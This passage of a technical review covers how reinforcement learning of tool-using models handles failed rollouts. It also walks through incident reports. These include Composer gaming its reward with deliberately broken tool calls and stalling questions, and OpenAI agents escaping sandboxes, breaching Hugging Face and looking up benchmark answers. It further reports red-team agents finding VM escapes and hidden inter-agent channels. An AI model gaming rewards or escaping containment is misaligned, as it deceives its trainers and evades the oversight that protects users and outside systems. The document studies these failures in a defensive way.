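Developers of language models have mostly asked whether to leave certain failures out of training. Three methods from 2025 do this in different ways:

- SimpleTIR, a method for mathematics with Python, drops every rollout in which some turn contains neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer.
- DAPO, a general method for training reasoning models, can leave rollouts that hit the length limit out of the loss.
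- DeepSWE, a model for fixing software bugs, applied a similar rule to rollouts that ran out of context, turns or time.

All three aim to make training more stable, and there are good reasons to expect them to. One reason is that improbable tokens tend to produce larger gradients. When the model writes a token to which it gave probability p, the gradient for that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99% and 0.99 for one with a probability of 1%. A rollout that has gone off course after a strange tool result may contain many improbable tokens, so it can change the weights much more than a normal one. Leaving out such rollouts prevents these large changes.

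The other reason to leave out a rollout that hits the length limit is that it may have been on its way to a correct answer, so a reward of zero would be a misleading measure of its reasoning.

Pu and colleagues handle some of the same failures in the opposite way. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software bugs, they gave crashes and timeouts the negative reward mentioned earlier. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. But they didn't repeat the run without the negative reward, so it's unclear whether the penalty helped. Comparing their score with DeepSWE's wouldn't answer this either, because the two projects used different models and training setups.

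Their experiments on AppWorld are better controlled. They retrained the same 14-billion-parameter model from scratch several times, changing one setting each time, and tested each version four times on 168 tasks. The full method solved 79.5%. Three of the changes affect how much the policy learns from failures:

| Change | Effect on failed or difficult rollouts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Give partial credit for each test passed | Some failures earn more than zero | 77.7% |
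| Average the loss within each rollout first | Each token in a long rollout counts less | 74.1% |
| Remove the hardest tasks | The policy never trains on the tasks it fails most | 73.5% |

Long rollouts often include errors from which the model recovered, but if the trainer averages within each rollout first, a token in a 20,000-token rollout counts a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token rollout. The lower score suggests that these recoveries were worth learning from.

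The result for the hardest tasks contradicts earlier projects on the same benchmark, which removed those tasks after finding them harmful. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to group size, because they sampled 32 rollouts per task and the earlier projects sampled at most 8. As the first section showed, small groups seldom contain both a success and a failure on a hard task. Filtering out hard tasks may therefore compensate for too little sampling, in which case it would help less as groups grow.

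These differences come from one training run per setting. The standard error from repeating the tests is about 0.5 percentage points, but that doesn't include variation between training runs, which is unknown. The researchers treat the 1.8-point loss from partial credit as suggestive. The other two losses are larger but could still be due to chance.

None of the variants changed how training handled server failures. Pu and colleagues point out that they did not retrain the model with every quarantined rollout scored as a failure. Doing so would put an upper limit on how much their results depend on excluding those rollouts.

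Their logs do show that a rule for overlong rollouts would hardly have mattered in this run. The length limit cut off 0.18% of rollouts on average, or about 470 of 259,200, and never more than 2.5% in one step. With a tighter limit, the same rule could affect a large share of the data. A measured benefit of filtering is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of rollouts the filter removed.

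### Why filtering can both help and harm

Filtering removes noisy or extreme contributions from the update, which can stabilise training. It also removes the training signal against the failures it filters out, as the calculation with eight rollouts in the previous section showed. Which effect matters more depends on why the rollouts failed.

Suppose a policy can solve a task with a careful method or a quick one. The careful method hits the turn limit in 40% of rollouts and succeeds in 90% of the rest, so it solves the task 54% of the time. The quick method never hits the limit and succeeds 60% of the time. If unfinished rollouts score zero, training favours the quick method by 60% to 54%. If the software drops them before it computes the group mean, training favours the careful method by 90% to 60%.

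If the finished product has the same turn limit as training, it is correct to give zero reward to rollouts that run out of turns, and filtering them out teaches the policy to waste turns. But the limit may be looser in use. Pu and colleagues trained with at most 50 turns and later allowed 100, with almost twice as much text. On the harder of their two test sets, the share of tasks solved rose from 54.6% to 66.1%, although they also changed the sampling settings. Some rollouts that ran out of turns in training would presumably have succeeded under the looser limits, so a zero reward would have discouraged behaviour that worked in use.

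Unlike a careful attempt that hit the limit before finishing, an endless loop would fail under any limit. A filter based only on how a rollout ended would drop both. SimpleTIR's rule has a similar limitation, since the model itself writes the turns without usable code. Cursor had a related problem in production, which the next section describes.

### An experiment that could separate the two effects

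None of these studies randomised how training handles sandbox refusals. The drone experiments come closest, because they changed only the record and repeated each run with ten seeds. But in those experiments the software always carried out another action instead, whereas a refused tool call produces only an error message.

A direct test would start several training runs from the same model, with the same tasks and sandbox, and randomly assign each run one of four treatments:

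| Treatment | Failed rollouts in the group mean | Failed rollouts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Yes | Yes |
| Mask | Yes | No |
| Drop | No | No |
| Random drop | Same as for other rollouts | Same as for other rollouts |

In the last treatment, the software drops as many rollouts as in the third but chooses them at random. This shows how much of any effect comes from training on less data. If failed rollouts destabilise training, updates should be smaller and steadier under "mask" and "drop" than under "keep". If dropping failed rollouts removes a useful signal, failures should become rarer under "keep" but not under "drop", with "mask" in between.

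The experiment should also separate failures by cause. Researchers can add server faults at random, as Zhou and colleagues did to test Belayer, so they know which failures the policy didn't cause. They could then drop the added faults in every run and vary only how they treat the policy's own failures. For refusals that don't end a rollout, they could keep, penalise or mask the tokens of the refused call and leave the rest of the rollout unchanged.

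The outcome measures matter as much as the treatments. Researchers should count every failure in the final test, including those that the training software dropped. They should also use a log that the policy cannot reach to count attempted violations, including disguised ones.

At full scale, such an experiment with four treatments and three seeds each would take roughly 32,000 GPU-hours, since the main AppWorld run took about 2,690. A small model with a Python tool would need much less compute. Dong and Qin, for example, were able to train 18 pairs of models on school mathematics to study tokenisation.

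## Reports from training runs where blocking or recording went wrong

Much of the evidence from full-scale training comes from developers' reports of what went wrong in their own runs. Each report covers one system, and the developers chose what to publish. A report can show that a failure is possible, and often how it happened, but not how likely it is in other systems.

### Discarded tool calls at Cursor

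Cursor trains its Composer models on real use as well as in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor puts a version of the model into its product, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if tests show no significant regression. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens.

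At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Cursor now keeps these examples and counts them as negative.

The update can produce this behaviour without any intention, though Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate. As the theory showed, discarding an example has the same effect as scoring it zero, which is better than the average on a task where most attempts earn a negative reward. On easy tasks, a broken call would give up a likely positive reward. Training therefore favoured broken calls only where the policy was likely to fail, and the request contained enough information to predict when that was.

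A filter like this can also hide the problem from the people watching the run. Suppose users send 100 requests. Composer solves 90% of the 60 easy ones and 20% of the 40 hard ones, and then learns to break its calls on all the hard ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests solved | 62 | 54 |
| Examples left in the training data | 100 | 60 |
| Success rate in the training data | 62% | 90% |

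The success rate in the training data rises while the model gets worse. The number of discarded examples goes from 0 to 40, so counting them would reveal the change immediately.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use because users notice when their work isn't done, so each hack amounts to a bug report. This assumes that the user's reaction reaches the trainer, but in this case the filter removed the reaction along with the broken call.

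Jackson and colleagues report a second case, in which Cursor discarded nothing. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and changed the reward function. Penalizing every question would have been the wrong fix, because Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous.

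Both cases support the explanation that a policy moves towards whatever behaviour the reward doesn't score. But they come from one team and one product, and Cursor doesn't report how many calls were broken before or after the repair. In a comparison run with users, Cursor found that real-time training of Composer 1.5 increased edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Those figures measure the effect of the whole method, so they don't show how much the repair contributed.

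Counting all invalid calls as negative also penalizes the policy when the software is at fault, for example when a parser cuts off a correct call, as one did in ClawGym II. Developers can find such cases if they keep the raw tokens.

### Penalising only the failed call

A negative reward for a whole rollout discourages everything in it, including the useful calls. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another coding model, uses a more targeted method. Its reward includes a penalty for tool calls that fail because of missing or incorrect parameters, whether or not the rollout succeeds. The team trains with PPO and a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. Each token's advantage is

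Âₜ = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ δₜ₊ₗ, with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at token t, and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction at that point. So δₜ measures how much better or worse the result was than the critic predicted. The factor γλ, which is below 1 in this example, gives later values of δ less weight.

If a failed call brings a penalty of 0.1 that the critic didn't expect, and γλ is 0.95, the penalty lowers the advantage of the call's last token by 0.1. It lowers the advantage of a token 20 places earlier by 0.036 and of one 100 places earlier by 0.0006, and it doesn't affect later tokens. If advantages were instead computed by comparing a group of eight rollouts, without dividing by the standard deviation, the same penalty would lower the advantage of every token in the rollout by 0.0875.

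KAT-Coder-V2.5's critic can prevent the penalty from giving a failed call the intended negative advantage. During training, the critic may receive information that the policy doesn't have, such as the final test results and later turns. If it learns to predict the penalty from those turns, its prediction before the call already includes the 0.1, so δ is zero.

### Sandbox failures in KAT-Coder's training

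The same report describes problems early in the reinforcement learning of the previous model, KAT-Coder-V2. Training often crashed, and even more often the reward rose slowly. The team blamed the learning algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning its settings and trying variants. They later checked a sample of early rollouts for the cause of each failure and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

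One common fault in the KwaiKAT team's training runs came from a lack of disk space. Training needed many large container images at once, and the disks of the machines hosting the sandboxes were about 95% full at peak times. The machines were clearing out old files almost continuously, which slowed some sandboxes so much that they timed out. These timeouts made 6 to 7% of all rollouts invalid. The team changed the image software to delete images that the next training steps were unlikely to need, instead of raising the time limit, which would have hidden the symptom without freeing any disk space.

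Another fault affected the rewards directly. When the software set up a remote sandbox, it could overwrite some of the system's environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they run. Some of the programs that checked solutions then read the wrong values and gave wrong verdicts, which corrupted the results for another 6 to 7% of samples.

| | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
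|---|---|---|
| Disk space in use | About 95% at peak | About 60% in steady operation |
| Rollouts made invalid by timeouts | 6–7% | Below 1% |
| Samples with corrupted verdicts | 6–7% | Below 1% |
| Sandbox feedback errors overall | About 16% | Below 2% |

A wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one. Suppose 6.5% of verdicts are flipped at random. If one method succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, their recorded success rates will be 58.7% and 41.3%. The better method still scores higher, and the gap shrinks by only 13%.

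The damage is greater on tasks that the policy always fails, because every update there would come from false successes. A group of eight failures should produce no update, but 42% of such groups would now contain at least one false success. If there is exactly one, it gets an advantage of 2.65, and the update strongly reinforces a failed attempt.

Random errors average out over many groups, but an overwritten variable is more likely to affect the same task every time, because that task's checker is the one that reads it. If the checker reverses every verdict and two of eight rollouts are correct, the trainer receives six successes and two failures, and the update discourages the two correct solutions. If the checker fails every rollout, the group provides no training signal. The report doesn't break the errors down in this way.

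Some faults affected what the model read. In the most severe cases, a single sandbox error left the tool results empty for about the next 40 steps. The policy chose dozens of actions without seeing what the previous ones had done, but its final reward was calculated as if it had seen every result.

After the repairs, training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team's earlier fixes to the algorithm hadn't solved the problem, which makes their diagnosis more convincing. But the report doesn't give the size of the audited sample or a comparison in which only the sandbox changed. It also describes other measures meant to steady training, including the new critic, and these may account for some of the improvement.

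In Liu and colleagues' two runs, 0.13% and 7.7% of rollouts ended in a persistent sandbox error. KwaiKAT's 16% is higher, but it includes rollouts that continued after a fault, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that error rates depend heavily on the system, so a developer can't rely on another team's figure.

The team also found that re-tokenising the history changed the recorded tokens in about 40% of samples from tasks of around 200 turns. Dong and Qin found changes in at most 5.2% of rollouts, but length could explain much of the difference. If every turn carried the same independent risk, a risk of about 1 in 400 would affect 40% of 200-turn rollouts. KwaiKAT's software now bypasses the usual chat interface, so the trainer receives exactly the tokens the model generated.

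The KwaiKAT team deliberately adds missing packages, temporary command failures and cut-off output to its training examples, so that the model learns to continue its diagnosis when something goes wrong. The developers know about these faults and the tests still judge the result correctly, neither of which was true of the accidental failures.

### A code server without a memory limit

KAT-Coder's time limit stopped code for the wrong reason. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, describe a server with no time limit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to solve codebreaking puzzles whose answer is a hidden piece of text. For each update, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles, with up to four tool calls per attempt. The server ran the model's Python code and kept the variables between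 calls.

The server ran whatever code it received, so when the model wrote a script that needed far too much memory, such as one to list every six-character string, the container crashed. The 95 printable ASCII characters form about 735 billion such strings, and at roughly 64 bytes each in Python, the list would take 47 TB. Using only lower-case letters, it would still need about 20 GB, so a 1 GB memory cap would have stopped either version early.

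The paper doesn't say whether these crashes happened during training or only in tests of existing models. In the tests, smaller models were more likely to write such scripts when they received a hint, because it often led them to try every possibility. The same could easily happen in training, where Muzsai and colleagues also used hints in some runs.

The reward gave 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a correctly formatted call and 1 for the right answer. A script that crashed the container would presumably not earn the 0.5, which gave the policy some reason to avoid such scripts, but the lower reward would come only after the crash. During training, the share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%. That figure covers every kind of error, so it doesn't show whether scripts that used too much memory became rarer.

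The researchers recommend timeouts, memory limits and a list of permitted instructions, but they don't report a run that used them. One case is fairly strong evidence for this failure because the cause is simple and anyone can reproduce it. The paper's abstract calls the execution environment secure, so readers have reason to check such descriptions for specific limits.

### OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026

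In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its research environments and its monitoring. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for the company's most serious alerts, which concern likely violations of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

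On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. The agent was working on a search task and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. Rediff, an Indian news site, quotes at length from OpenAI's report on the incident. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* that the agent sent the chatbot at least 20 queries.

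OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert fell under the August rule, the pause came about two hours late. A run at the pace of Liu and colleagues' would have made about 13 policy updates in two and a half hours, though OpenAI's run may have been faster or slower.

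OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It wrote that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. The safety case evidently also depended on someone or something stopping the run promptly after an alert.

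According to Rediff, OpenAI now blocks this kind of access in two separate places, either of which would have stopped the agent. OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones, but important because it was the first since the hardening that followed July. This is OpenAI's own assessment, but its account includes unflattering details, such as the failed automatic stop, which make it more informative than a report of success.

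### Why a correct penalty was not enough

OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". In Cursor's case, by contrast, the trainer received no negative reward for the bad behaviour.

One reason not to rely on reward alone is that the outside service has already received the queries when the trainer applies the penalty. Another is that rare actions are seldom penalized. Suppose a policy tries to leave its sandbox in one rollout out of 100,000. With 2,880 rollouts per update, as in the AppWorld run, this would happen about once in 35 updates, and training on other tasks could weaken the penalty's effect in between. Each successful attempt would still be a breach. A network limit works on the first attempt, however rare attempts are.

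After a correct penalty in one rollout, the policy may learn not to leave the sandbox, or it may learn only to avoid the kind of attempt that the reward recognised. In one example from the theory, a penalty for getting caught made the disguised version of a forbidden action relatively more attractive.

The decision shows that OpenAI didn't accept a correct reward as sufficient grounds to continue. It doesn't prove that the penalty had failed or that the model's weights were damaged, since OpenAI may have concluded that one model wasn't worth the uncertainty. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) takes the same position more generally, stating that the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment (training a model to behave as intended).

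In the same post, OpenAI concludes from the July incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough to contain highly capable models. Its guidelines, published on 29 September, therefore combine several measures, as The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding exploits, test the sandbox with versions of the model in training, and keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. A serious alert should call a person and pause the run automatically.

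By November, OpenAI also had a faster way to stop a run. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a system called Control Room, which halts further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the software that generates the model's text, so it works even if the job has no working shutdown of its own. But much of the delay in September seems to have come before anyone gave a stop order, and Control Room doesn't shorten that part. Reducing it would require either having the alert trigger the stop automatically or giving staff a clear rule about when to act.

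OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew about the incident when they built the system. A replay also can't test whether people would have acted on the alert, so the September incident was a better test of that.

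In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

### OpenAI's decision to train offline

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, whose main point is that its most advanced models train without live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's accompanying statement. The models use what OpenAI calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages in which they can still learn to browse, search and use applications.

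The agent in the September incident was already supposed to be using a stored copy of the web, so the decision to train offline would not by itself have prevented the breach. The more important change between the incident and the November post was in enforcement. In the post, OpenAI lists sandboxes with restricted privileges, virtual machines around them, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. A fault in one layer should no longer be enough to connect a model to an outside service.

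Before the restart, OpenAI used teams of agents, based on its models with the strongest hacking abilities, to search the research environment for weaknesses. According to the statement in ETV Bharat, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without the monitors detecting it. They did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and hidden channels for communication between agents.

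Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI had kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. Both findings can be true, since limited access that sets off an alarm isn't an easy hidden route. OpenAI says it has since installed patches and tightened the network rules.

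In any training system, the operators' log has to be stored outside the sandbox, so the connection that carries it is another possible way out. Developers can reduce the risk by having the receiving service accept records without returning anything, but they still have to test that service like any other part of the boundary.

The search for weaknesses relied on OpenAI's current models and the time and computing power available, so it can't prove that none remain, and a later model may find more. OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue the search and has made large tests of this kind part of its safety cases.

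Training offline also limits what a model can learn. A stored page doesn't change after the model submits a form, and it contains nothing published since the copy was made. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI holds that training and most testing don't need the internet. Cursor, by contrast, uses real-time training because a simulation never matches real use exactly, and users are especially hard to simulate. The two companies are training for different purposes, and neither has published a comparison of the same model trained both ways.

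A stored copy of the web can also contain answers. Before it reached the outside chatbot, the agent in September had guessed which benchmark its task came from, downloaded the benchmark's dataset from the stored copy and searched it for the solution. Developers therefore have to remove the answers from whatever they copy into an offline environment.

The policy was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI repeated that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Business Standard reports that OpenAI intends to keep the block until it believes its safeguards are adequate.
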